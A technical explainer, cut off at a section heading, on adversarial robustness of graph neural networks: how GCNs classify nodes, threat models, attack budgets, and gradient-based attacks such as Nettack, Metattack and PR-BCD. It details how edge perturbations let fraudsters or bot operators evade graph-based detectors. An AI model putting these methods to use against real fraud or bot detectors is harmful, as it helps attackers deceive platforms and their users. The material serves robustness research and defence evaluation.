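# Robustness of graph neural networks when the attacker's knowledge and method are unknown

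## How a graph neural network classifies a node, and how a changed graph misleads it

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of nodes, such as research papers or bank accounts, and edges between them, such as citations or payments. Each layer of a GNN updates a node's features using its current features and those of its neighbours, so a two-layer model's output for a node depends on everything up to two edges away. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields that use GNNs, including recommendation, drug discovery and fraud detection.

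In fraud detection, unlike in drug discovery, some of the people behind the data benefit when the model is wrong. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), the first study of attacks on this kind of model, gives the examples of spammers who plant false information in social networks and fraudsters who manipulate online reviews. In one scenario, a fraudster hijacks a few accounts and uses them to change how the model classifies an account the fraudster does not control. A fraudster could do something similar in a payment network, where every small transfer to an honest customer adds an edge to the graph. The defender rarely knows how much the attacker has learned about the model or how they choose which edges to change, and a defence that stops one method may fail against another.

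### From features and links to a class

The adjacency matrix A of a graph with N nodes is an N × N table with a 1 in row i, column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row per node. In a citation network, where each node is a paper, the row records which words occur in the paper. Each node also has a class label, such as the paper's topic. Only a few nodes' labels are known, and the task is to predict the others.

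*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses only 20 labelled papers per class for training. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven classes, that makes 140 labels, about 5% of the nodes. On the larger Pubmed network, it makes 60 labels for 19,717 papers. The unlabelled papers still take part in training because their words and citations belong to the graph on which the model runs. This is called transductive learning.

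The model that Kipf and Welling introduced, the graph convolutional network (GCN), remains the usual undefended baseline. One layer of it computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here each row of $H^{(l)}$ is a list of numbers representing one node at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}$ is X. The matrix $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with an edge added from every node to itself, so that a node's own features count along with its neighbours'. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde{d}_i$ is the number of node i's edges plus one. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and σ is a non-linear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

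For a single node i, the formula adds up the representations of i and its neighbours, after multiplying each node j's representation by $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$. A neighbour with many links therefore counts for less than a neighbour with few. Kipf and Welling chose this scaling because an earlier version of the rule could make values explode or vanish over many layers.

Their standard model stacks two layers and ends in a softmax, a function that turns each node's scores into class probabilities. If $Z_{vc}$ is the probability that node v belongs to class c, training minimises

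$$\ell_{\text{train}} = -\sum_{v \in V_L} \ln Z_{v,c_v},$$

where $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes and $c_v$ the known class of v. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the right class on those few nodes.

Edges contribute a great deal to a GCN's accuracy. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reported 80% accuracy for a two-layer GCN and 56% for an ordinary two-layer network that ignores the edges. An attacker who edits edges therefore changes the information that produced this gain.

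Averaging over neighbours helps most obviously when linked nodes tend to share a class. This tendency is called homophily. The textbook example is papers that mostly cite work on their own topic. The opposite is heterophily. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of fraudsters, who often transact with honest users. The simplest measure of homophily is edge homophily, the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class.

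### What counts as a successful attack

Papers on attacks often use four numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly on the unchanged graph. The classification margin of a node is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.5 and the other two classes 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is 0.2. A negative margin means the prediction is wrong. The budget, Δ, is the maximum number of edges or features the attacker may change. The misclassification rate is the share of attacked nodes that the model under attack, called the victim, misclassifies.

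A misclassification rate depends on which nodes are attacked as well as on the attack, so a rate of 30% does not mean that accuracy fell by 30 points. For example, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, attack 50 nodes at a time, all of which the victim model classified correctly before the attack. Ten of the 50 are the correctly classified nodes with the smallest margins.

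The attacker's task is a search. Among all graphs within the budget, find the one that does the most harm. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write the budget for edge changes as

$$\|A' - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta,$$

where A′ is the changed adjacency matrix and the left side counts the entries that differ. The 2 is there because an undirected edge fills two entries of the table. Let Φ(A) stand for all graphs that meet this condition, $f_\theta$ for the model with weights θ, and y for the true labels.

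In an evasion attack the graph changes after training, and the weights stay as they were:

$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X),\, y\big), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\, \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A, X),\, y\big).$$

In a poisoning attack the graph changes first, and the victim then trains on the result:

$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X),\, y\big), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\, \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A', X),\, y\big).$$

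The two problems differ only by a prime mark in the training loss on the right. The second is much harder to solve because its weights depend on the graph the attacker chooses. To know a candidate graph's exact effect, the attacker has to train a model on it.

The attack loss need not be the training loss. For a single target node $v_0$ with class $c_{\text{old}}$, Zügner and colleagues maximise

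$$\max_{c \ne c_{\text{old}}} \ln Z_{v_0,c} - \ln Z_{v_0,c_{\text{old}}},$$

which is the margin on a logarithmic scale with its sign reversed. Once it rises above zero, the attack has succeeded. An attack on overall accuracy instead sums a loss over all test nodes.

Whether evasion or poisoning is the realistic problem depends on how the model is used. A firm that trains once and then applies the model to a growing graph faces evasion, while a firm that retrains on the current graph faces poisoning. Zügner and colleagues regarded poisoning as the natural case for transductive learning, where the test nodes are already present during training. Poisoning is harder to compute, but it is not necessarily less harmful. Ngo and colleagues tested undefended models on three homophilous graphs. With one changed edge per target, Nettack, the method from the 2018 study, caused 28% misclassification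 on average under evasion and 32% when the victim retrained on the changed graph.

An attacker cannot feasibly try every combination of edge changes, even on a small graph. A single target node in Cora has 2,707 possible edges, present or absent, and there are about 10¹⁵ ways to pick five of them to flip. Attack methods differ largely in how they avoid checking most of these combinations.

### A worked example

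A toy model shows why changing a handful of edges can mislead a graph neural network. Every node of class A has the feature +1, and every node of class B has the feature −1. The model has one layer and no trained weights. It averages a node's feature with those of its neighbours and predicts A if the result is positive and B if it is negative.

Take a target of class A with three neighbours, all of class A. The average is (1 + 3)/4 = 1. Now the attacker adds k edges to nodes of class B. Each adds −1 to the sum and 1 to the count, so the average becomes

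$$\frac{4-k}{4+k}.$$

The value is 0.6 with one added edge, 0.33 with two, 0.14 with three, and exactly zero with four. A fifth edge makes it −1/9 and flips the prediction, although the target's own feature and its three genuine neighbours have not changed.

A target with only one A-neighbour starts from the same value of 1, and the model is just as sure of it. After k added edges its average is

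$$\frac{2-k}{2+k}.$$

The first edge takes it down to 0.33, the second to zero, and the third to −0.2. Three edges suffice.

In general, a target with d neighbours of its own class needs d + 2 added edges. Deleting edges does not reduce the number of changes needed here, because removing a genuine neighbour lowers the sum by one, just as adding a false one does. Deletions alone never flip the sign, because the target's own +1 remains. Combined with additions, however, they can make the final value more negative. With d = 3, five additions give −1/9, while three deletions and two additions give −1/3.

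Nodes with few links are therefore easier to attack. The prediction on the clean graph doesn't reveal this, since both targets above began with the same score. This matters particularly for fraud, because a newly opened account has few links and its owner may want its class to change. Ngo and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models, where low-degree nodes were much easier to flip than high-degree ones. Zügner and colleagues allowed for it by setting the budget to the target's degree plus two, which is also the exact number that the toy model requires. With that budget, a GCN retrained on the changed graph classified only 1% of their Cora targets correctly, down from 90%.

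Real nodes often flip after fewer changes than the toy ones, because their neighbourhoods are already mixed and a paper's words are weaker evidence than the +1 in the toy example. On Cora, Ngo and colleagues ran six established attacks against an undefended GCN. With one changed edge per target, the attacks flipped between 26% and 32% of the targets under evasion.

With the GCN's scaling, unlike with plain averaging, it matters which B-nodes the attacker links to. In the earlier example, the target has three A-neighbours, and five added edges flip the sign under plain averaging. Suppose each A-neighbour has two further links, and the GCN weights $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$ replace the plain average. The attacker then needs only three edges if the chosen B-nodes have no other links, but eight if they have fourteen other links each. An attacker who knows only that the model is a GCN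 can use this, because they can work out every node's degree from the links alone.

All of this assumes homophily. Where nodes of class A mostly link to class B, a model can learn to treat a B-neighbour as a sign of class A, so adding an edge between two A-nodes can mislead it. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (Platonov, Babenko and colleagues, 2022) reports that GraphSAGE, a common GNN, did well on artificial graphs even under strong heterophily, as long as a neighbour's class carried information about the node's own. Its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.93 with that information and only 0.05 with homophily. An attack that always joins unlike nodes therefore relies on homophily, which the graph may not have.

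### The graphs behind most of the evidence

Much of the published testing uses six datasets. In the figures below, every graph is treated as undirected, without repeated edges. The figures for Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and ogbn-arxiv come from the 2022 paper by Platonov and colleagues, and those for Chameleon and Squirrel come from *Representation Learning on Heterophilic Graph with Directional Neighborhood Attention* (2024). The average degree is calculated from the first two columns.

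| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Average degree | Classes | Edge homophily | Adjusted homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 3.9 | 7 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,552 | 2.7 | 6 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 31,371 | 27.6 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 198,353 | 76.3 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,157,799 | 13.7 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

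Four of the six are citation networks. Chameleon and Squirrel consist of Wikipedia articles and the links between them, and each article's class is one of five bands of monthly traffic.

The last column corrects a flaw in edge homophily, whose value depends on how many classes there are and how large each is. If 90% of nodes belong to one class, most edges will join like with like by accident. Adjusted homophily subtracts the level expected by chance:

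$$h_{\text{adj}} = \frac{h_{\text{edge}} - \sum_k \bar{p}_k^2}{1 - \sum_k \bar{p}_k^2},$$

where $\bar{p}_k$ is the share of all edge ends that sit at nodes of class k. The correction can be drastic. A dataset called questions, with two classes, has an edge homophily of 0.84 and an adjusted homophily of 0.02. Chameleon and Squirrel also come out close to zero, so although papers routinely call them heterophilous, their links are nearly unrelated to class. They are a poor stand-in for a payment network in which fraudsters seek out honest customers.

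Cora and Citeseer, the datasets on which many well-known attacks were demonstrated, also have low average degrees. Most of their nodes have few neighbors, and the worked example shows that such nodes are easy to attack.

Papers report different edge counts for the same dataset. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2026) lists 62,792 edges for Chameleon, about twice the number above, which suggests that each edge is counted in both directions. Attacks on overall accuracy often have a budget set as a percentage of the edges, so the same percentage can allow twice as many changes if edges are counted twice. The same name can also refer to different datasets. The "Cora" in the 2018 attack study is a variant called Cora-ML, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges.

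Chameleon and Squirrel have a worse problem with duplicate nodes. Platonov and colleagues reported in 2023 that more than half of the nodes in each graph have the same traffic figure and the same outgoing links as another node. Copies of one article appear in both the training and test sets, so a model can find the answer by matching neighbourhoods. GraphSAGE classified 75% of Chameleon's duplicates correctly and 46% of the other nodes. Without the duplicates, GCN accuracy on Chameleon fell from 50% to 41%, and *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) reports 36% on Chameleon and 35% on Squirrel. The original versions nevertheless remain standard, and the node counts in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark are those of the unfiltered graphs. The duplicates may distort attack results in particular, because adding an edge to one breaks the match that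 revealed its label. Some of the fragility that researchers measure on these two graphs could therefore come from losing a leak that no real application would have.

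## Describing the attacker: knowledge, access, aim and budget

The attacker in the worked example knew every node's class, could link the target to any node, and could add as many edges as needed. Few real attackers have all three advantages. A threat model is a written statement of what the attacker knows, what they can change and when, what they want, and how much they may change. Two people who test the same defence under different threat models will get different results, and they can explain the difference only if both wrote down their assumptions.

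### What the attacker knows

A reproducible threat model states whether the attacker knows each of seven things: the graph's links, the node features, the training labels, the model's architecture, its trained parameters, its outputs, and the defence. An attacker can easily know some of these without the others. On many social networks, for example, anyone can see who follows whom, but only the company knows which accounts its staff have marked as bots. For outputs, the threat model also states how many queries the attacker can make and whether they return class probabilities or only the predicted class. With probabilities, the attacker can tell after every attempt whether the margin shrank, instead of learning nothing until the predicted class flips.

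Researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge as white-box (full), grey-box (partial) or black-box (little or none), but "black-box" has no settled meaning. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) hides the model and its defence from a black-box attacker but provides the whole graph, the training labels and a limited number of queries. In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020), the attacker has no access to parameters, predictions or training labels, and knows only roughly what type of model it is attacking. *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) provides only the adjacency matrix and calls such an attacker "uninformed". Ngo and colleagues define black-box as no access to parameters or labels, which leaves open what else the attacker knows or can access.

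| Setting | Links | Features | Training labels | Architecture | Parameters | Outputs | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, Zheng and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Grey-box, Ngo and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no | no | not stated | no |
| Black-box, Zheng and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no | no | limited queries | no |
| Black-box, Ngo and colleagues | not stated | not stated | no | not stated | no | not stated | not stated |
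| Black-box, Ma and colleagues | yes | general knowledge | no | rough type | no | no | not stated |
| Uninformed, Hussain and colleagues | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The black-box attacker of Zheng and colleagues has all the knowledge and access of Ngo and colleagues' grey-box attacker, and can also query the victim model. The same method can therefore have different labels. Zheng and colleagues list Metattack, a 2019 poisoning attack on overall accuracy, as black-box, while Ma and colleagues list it as grey-box. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) explains that such attacks count as grey-box because they need the training labels to build a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker trains and attacks in place of the victim.

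Recent papers still use "black-box" for different settings. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) withholds the training data from the attacker but allows a limited number of queries. *PEANUT* (2026) uses "restricted black-box" for a setting in which the attacker may still see confidence scores or some of the model's internal representations. Readers should look for the seven items before comparing a "black-box" result with any other.

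A poisoning attacker acts before the victim's final parameters exist, so the attacker can know at most the training procedure, or the parameters of a model trained on the clean graph.

### What the attacker can change, and when

An attacker's access is independent of its knowledge, and neither of the two attackers described here is simply weaker than the other. Hussain and colleagues' attacker knows only the links, but may add an edge between any two nodes. Ma and colleagues' attacker may alter at most r nodes, none with more than m links, because somebody who runs a few bot accounts cannot edit a celebrity's profile. It adds the same small noise vector to the features of each node it chooses.

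Zügner and colleagues describe access with a set of attacker nodes, $\mathcal{A}$. The attacker can change only the features of nodes in $\mathcal{A}$ and edges with at least one end in $\mathcal{A}$. In a direct attack, $\mathcal{A}$ contains only the target. In an influencer attack, such as the earlier case of the hijacked accounts, the target is outside $\mathcal{A}$. In their influencer experiments, the attacker controls five randomly chosen neighbours of the target. These rules still allow a new edge from a hijacked account to the target. A threat model should specify whether the attacker may add such an edge, because one can do much more harm than a change two steps away.

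Node injection leaves existing nodes alone and adds new ones. If the rows of $A_a$ record which existing nodes each new node links to, and $X_a$ holds the new nodes' features, the victim receives

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & A_a^{\top} \\ A_a & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_a \end{bmatrix}.$$

The zero block prevents links between the new nodes, since such links would make the nodes easier to spot. Zheng and colleagues consider injection more realistic than modification, because changing existing nodes requires authority over them.

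Besides the choice between evasion and poisoning, timing includes whether the model had access to the test nodes during training. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that, with this access, a defence against evasion can achieve perfect robustness by storing the clean graph and substituting it for whatever graph arrives later. Accuracy under attack then equals clean accuracy, but the defence is useless for any account that opens after training. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar weakness in a 2020 competition, where defenders could memorise the genuine nodes and pick out the injected ones. Both groups therefore test inductively, which means giving the model access to the test nodes only after training.

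### What the attacker wants, and how much they may change

A targeted attack tries to change the prediction for a chosen node, while a global attack tries to reduce accuracy over all test nodes. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, call these "integrity attacks" and "availability attacks", terms from security, and judge global attacks easier to detect when the attacker poisons the training data. The threat model should also specify the direction of the error. For example, a fraudster wants to be labelled "legitimate", so a test that also counts honest customers flipped to "fraudster" includes the aim of a different attacker, perhaps a competitor who wants somebody else's account blocked.

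Budgets come in three common forms: a share of all edges, a share of the target's degree, or a fixed count. Even a small share of all edges usually allows many changes. Gosch and colleagues note that 5% on Cora-ML means 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 links. That total counts each edge in both directions. Counting each edge once gives 399, which is still enough deletions to remove every link from about 70 average nodes. To prevent this, Gosch and colleagues add local limits, which cap the changes at each node, to the global limit.

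A budget that allows a fixed number of changes per node affects nodes with few links the most. If a node has three links, five changes can replace most of its neighbourhood, but the same five barely affect a node with a hundred. Setting the budget as a share of each node's degree treats the two more evenly, although rounding matters for nodes with one or two links.

Different kinds of change also need separate limits. Zügner and colleagues count feature changes and edge changes toward a single total, so altering one word in a paper counts the same as adding a citation, though one may be harder for a real attacker than the other. For injection, limiting the number of new nodes constrains the attacker little unless their edges are also capped. A usage example in the *Graph Robustness Benchmark* allows 20 new nodes with up to 20 edges each, which adds up to 400 edges to a version of Cora with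 5,148, or about 8%.

Zheng and colleagues found that the ranking of methods hardly changed when they varied the limits. Testing at a single budget may therefore be enough to compare defences, but a platform cannot use such a test to work out how many accounts an attacker could get past its detector.

### When a change counts as legitimate

Someone attacking an image classifier may alter pixels as long as a person still sees the same picture. Nobody can check a graph with 20,000 nodes by eye, so researchers use statistical tests instead.

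Zügner and colleagues test the degree distribution. They fit a power law, $p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$, to the node degrees of the original graph, to those of the changed graph, and to both pooled together. With $l$ for the log-likelihood of each fit, they compute

$$\Lambda = 2\,\big[\,l(\text{original}) + l(\text{changed}) - l(\text{pooled})\,\big].$$

A Λ near zero means that two separate curves fit the data hardly better than one shared curve. The attacker may make a change only if Λ stays below about 0.004. This limit is very strict, since two samples drawn from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time.

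A second test covers features. The attacker may delete any word from a paper but may add only words that fit the ones already there. Let $S_u$ be the paper's original words, $E_{ij} = 1$ if words i and j occur together anywhere in the dataset, and $d_j$ the number of different words that j occurs with. The score of a new word i is

$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|} \sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j},$$

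and it must exceed half the highest possible score. Suppose a paper has two words, a technical term that occurs with 10 others and a common word that occurs with 40. The highest possible score is 0.0625, so the threshold is 0.031. A new word that has occurred only with the technical term scores 0.05 and passes. One that has occurred only with the common word scores 0.0125 and fails. Researchers still use both tests, for example in *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025).

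The degree test cannot rule out large changes to the graph. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) observe in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that an attacker can replace two edges, a–b and c–d, with a–d and c–b. Every node keeps its degree, so Λ stays at zero. Repeating the swap eventually rewires the whole graph.

Zheng and colleagues raise a more practical objection about poisoning. A defender who has the clean graph can train on it, while one who lacks it has nothing to compare the changed graph with. Even a suspicious degree distribution would not reveal which edges are false. But the defender can see when an edge joins two nodes with very different features, and some defences use this. Zheng and colleagues conclude that "unnoticeable" should mean that the defender cannot notice the change with the information available to them.

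A large enough change to the graph may also change the right answer. In the toy model, the prediction for a target with three A-neighbours flips to B after the target gains five B-neighbours. If the target's class is uncertain and its neighbours are evidence for it, B may now be the better guess, in which case the model has made no mistake.

Gosch and colleagues measured how often this happens. Real graphs have no rule for determining a node's correct class after the graph is changed, so the researchers generated artificial graphs with 1,000 nodes and two classes. Each pair of nodes had a 0.63% chance of an edge if their classes matched and 0.15% if they differed, which gives about as many edges per node as Cora has. Because the researchers knew the generating process, they could calculate any node's most likely class before and after an attack. They then used the whole budget to add edges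 to nodes of the other class. The table shows the share of nodes whose most likely class changed, for graphs with increasingly informative features.

| Budget per node | Features alone give 68% accuracy | 83% | 93% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 edge | 9% | 4% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2 edges | 26% | 14% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 4 edges | 67% | 47% | 26% | 3% |
| The node's degree | 55% | 40% | 22% | 3% |
| The node's degree plus two | 99% | 81% | 52% | 9% |

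The last row is the budget that Zügner and colleagues introduced. When features are weak, for almost every node, some change to the graph within this budget makes the original label no longer the best guess. An ordinary test counts a model as robust if it keeps its old prediction after such a change, even though the model is ignoring evidence for a different label. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. On graphs where features alone gave 59% accuracy, and with a budget equal to the node's degree, over-robustness made up 30% of a GCN's measured robustness to a weak attack and 11% of its robustness to Nettack. Under strong attacks, models ranked the same whether or not the measure allowed for changed classes, but under weak attacks the ranking could change considerably.

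How far the objection applies to a real system depends on what its labels mean. A paper that cites only biology is probably about biology. But a bot that follows 50 real people is still a bot, because the label depends on who runs the account. Large perturbations are therefore still genuine attacks on bot detection, although no model that relies on the same links and features could resist all of them without misclassifying real people whose accounts look similar. A hijacked account, however, has changed class, so a model that still classifies it as legitimate is over-robust, which helps the attacker.

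### Whether the attacker knows the defence

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. For graphs, this principle requires testing a defence against attackers who know how it works. Zheng and colleagues partly agree. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence can stay completely secret, and expect a general defence to keep some of its robustness when attackers learn about it. Yet they hide the defence from attackers in their benchmark, because they consider a trained model deployed in secret the most common real case. Ngo and colleagues also argue that in practice neither side knows the other's model or strategy, and they exclude attacks designed to bypass a particular defence's mechanism from their study.

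Most attackers, such as someone running a few dozen fake accounts, are unlikely to know which defence a platform has installed. But the platform cannot check that the defence is still secret, since a former employee may reveal it or an attacker may guess it from the short list of published defences. A test with the defence hidden estimates the harm from an attacker who applies a standard method, and a test with the defence known estimates the harm from one who knows the defence. A platform needs both estimates, so the threat model should state which one a test provides.

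A description of the attacker should also state what the defender keeps secret, like the key in cryptography. Zheng and colleagues' white-box attacker knows everything except the random choices the model makes while running. A defence without such randomness can keep only its trained parameters secret.

### A threat model for a bot detector

*RoBCtrl* (2025), an attack on GNN-based detectors of social bots, notes that bot developers control only a few accounts and links in a vast network. They can rewrite a stolen profile or follow real users, but too many changes raise suspicion. The threat model below adds the remaining details, with illustrative numbers, for an imaginary platform whose graph links two accounts if either follows the other.

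| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Links | All public follows |
| Features | Public profiles and posts, but no login or device data |
| Training labels | None from the platform |
| Architecture | Some kind of GNN; type and depth unknown |
| Parameters | None |
| Outputs | Whether each controlled account survives or the platform suspends it, checked weekly; no scores |
| Defence | Unknown in the first test, fully known in the second |
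| Access | 20 bot accounts with at most 50 links each. The attacker may edit their profiles and add or remove the follows they make, but may not edit other accounts or open new ones |
| Timing | Evasion, between monthly retrainings; the 20 accounts were absent from the training graph |
| Aim | Targeted: one chosen account, now labelled "bot", receives the label "human" |
| Budget | Per account, changes to at most half its current links, rounded down, and never more than 10; at most 60 link changes in total. Separately, three profile fields per account |
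| Legitimacy | Follows stay below the platform's daily limit, and new profile values also occur on real accounts. The true label remains "bot" |
| Measurement | Misclassification rate over 200 targets, drawn at random from correctly detected bots and reported by degree, for five separately trained models |

The attacker could still train a surrogate despite the entry "none from the platform", because they know that their own 20 accounts are bots and can guess that well-known public figures are human. This gives them a small, biased training set. The outputs are a form of query, but the attacker loses an account with each suspension. A simulation that allows unlimited queries without this loss would overstate what the attacker can learn from the live system.

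## Attacks that follow gradients of the model or of a stand-in

In most published tests, the attacker knows the graph and the training labels but not the model's weights. The attacker trains a surrogate model, uses it to score possible changes, and applies the highest-scoring ones to the real graph. The scores usually come from gradients, which measure how fast a loss rises as each entry of the adjacency matrix increases.

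### Scoring a flip

In training, the gradient of a loss with respect to the weights determines how to adjust the weights. An attacker instead computes the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the adjacency matrix. One backward pass through the network gives a slope for every pair of nodes, linked or not. The attacker then gives each pair (u, v) the score

$$S(u,v) = (1 - 2A_{uv})\,\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A_{uv}}.$$

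The factor in brackets is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, so a high score means that flipping the pair should raise the loss, whether the flip adds or deletes an edge.

The score is only approximate, because a slope describes very small changes, while an edge is either present or absent. If the attacker links the toy target with three A-neighbours to a B-node, using a link of weight w, the average becomes (4 − w)/(4 + w). Its slope at w = 0 is −0.5, but a whole edge lowers the average by only 0.4. For the target with one A-neighbour, the slope predicts a fall of 1, and the actual fall is 0.67. Such errors don't always change the ranking of flips. Once the first target has two false links, the slopes predict a fall of 0.22 from adding a third and 0.11 from deleting a genuine link, while the actual falls are 0.19 and 0.13.

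Non-linear functions can cause worse errors. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ReLU, which rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1. The computed gradient at 0 is zero, so an attacker who relies on it would overlook the change. The paper's remedy is integrated gradients, which average the slope at several points between the current matrix and one filled with zeros (for deletions) or ones (for additions). Each point requires another gradient computation, and targets with small margins need more points.

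### One flip at a time: FGA and Nettack

FGA, the fast gradient attack of 2018, uses the plain gradient. According to *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the attacker flips the link with the largest gradient, recomputes the gradient on the changed graph, and repeats.

Nettack avoids slopes altogether, although papers often list it among gradient attacks. Its surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, so the two weight matrices merge into one:

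$$Z = \text{softmax}(\hat{A}^2 X W),$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with the GCN's self-edges and scaling. After training, XW is a fixed table with one row of class scores per node. The scores of target v are row v of $\hat{A}^2$ multiplied by this table, and that row contains the total weight of all two-step paths from v to each other node. To test a flip, the attacker only has to update one row, which is cheap enough to do for every candidate. The result is the exact effect on the surrogate. Errors come from the missing ReLU and, under poisoning, from the victim's retraining. The attacker keeps the best flip that passes the degree test and then starts the next round.

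FGA and Nettack perform similarly on citation networks but not elsewhere. In one-edge evasion tests by Ngo and colleagues, their results were within two points of each other on Cora, but on Chameleon FGA flipped 62% of an undefended GCN's targets and Nettack only 3%. Nettack's linear surrogate and its degree test are both possible causes of this gap.

Nettack can also serve as a crude global attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) runs it separately on each of a set of randomly chosen test nodes.

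### Differentiating through training: Metattack

Metattack accounts for the victim's retraining. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training, and computes how small changes to the matrix would affect the trained model's loss.

Suppose the surrogate trains for T steps with learning rate α, starting from weights $\theta_0$. Each step depends on the graph:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A).$$

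The final weights are therefore a function of A, and the chain rule gives the meta-gradient:

$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} = \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}.$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient, with the weights held fixed. The second accounts for the changed graph's effect on the weights, and computing it requires backpropagating through all T training steps. The attacker applies the score S to the meta-gradient, flips the best-scoring pair, retrains the surrogate on the changed graph, and repeats. With a budget of 5% of the edges, this takes 253 rounds on a version of Cora with 5,069 edges.

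The attacker must also choose which nodes the attack loss covers. One version of Metattack, Meta-Train, uses the labelled training nodes. The stronger version, Meta-Self, uses the unlabelled nodes, with the surrogate's predictions on the clean graph as pseudo-labels. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) applies meta-gradients beyond node classification, to poison a model that predicts missing links.

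### Many flips at once: PGD and PR-BCD

An attacker who flips one edge at a time cannot undo an early choice that later turns out badly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) postpones the choice of which edges to flip. It gives each pair of nodes a probability $p_{ij}$ of being flipped and runs the model on a graph with fractional edges, whose weights are $A_{ij} + p_{ij}$ where there was no edge and $A_{ij} - p_{ij}$ where there was one.

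1. Move all the probabilities a little in the direction that raises the attack loss.
2. If they now add up to more than the budget, subtract the same amount from each, setting any negative result to zero, until the sum equals the budget. This is the projection.

If three pairs have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the budget is one flip, the projection subtracts 0.27 from each and leaves 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03. After the last round, the attacker draws actual flips with these probabilities and rejects any draw that exceeds the budget.

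PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt et al., 2021) puts the memory needed for such an attack on Pubmed at about 20 GB. For ogbn-arxiv, a dense adjacency matrix alone would take 115 GB.

Their alternative, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), stores probabilities only for a random block of b pairs. After each update and projection, the attacker replaces the pairs whose probability has fallen to zero with new ones drawn at random. If more than half of the pairs in the block still have probabilities above zero, the attacker instead replaces the half with the lowest probabilities. In later rounds, the attacker stops drawing new pairs and fine-tunes the probabilities of those that remain. On a large graph the attacker never examines most pairs, but many different sets of flips do similar harm, so a search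 that misses the best set can still find a good one. Small blocks weaken the attack more on large graphs than on small ones, and extra rounds restore some of its strength.

Training a GCN on ogbn-arxiv and attacking it with PR-BCD took less than two minutes in total. A targeted version of the attack ran on a citation graph with 111 million nodes using 11 GB of memory. Geisler and colleagues estimate that earlier methods would need about a billion GB for the same graph. On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing roughly 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, about the same as a network that ignores the edges.

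Greedy flipping can produce a stronger attack than fractional edges. On Cora-ML with a 10% budget, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83% to 65%, and PGD lowered it to 66%. A greedy method that flips the node pairs with the largest gradients in random blocks lowered it to 62%.

### Narrowing the search: SGA and GOttack

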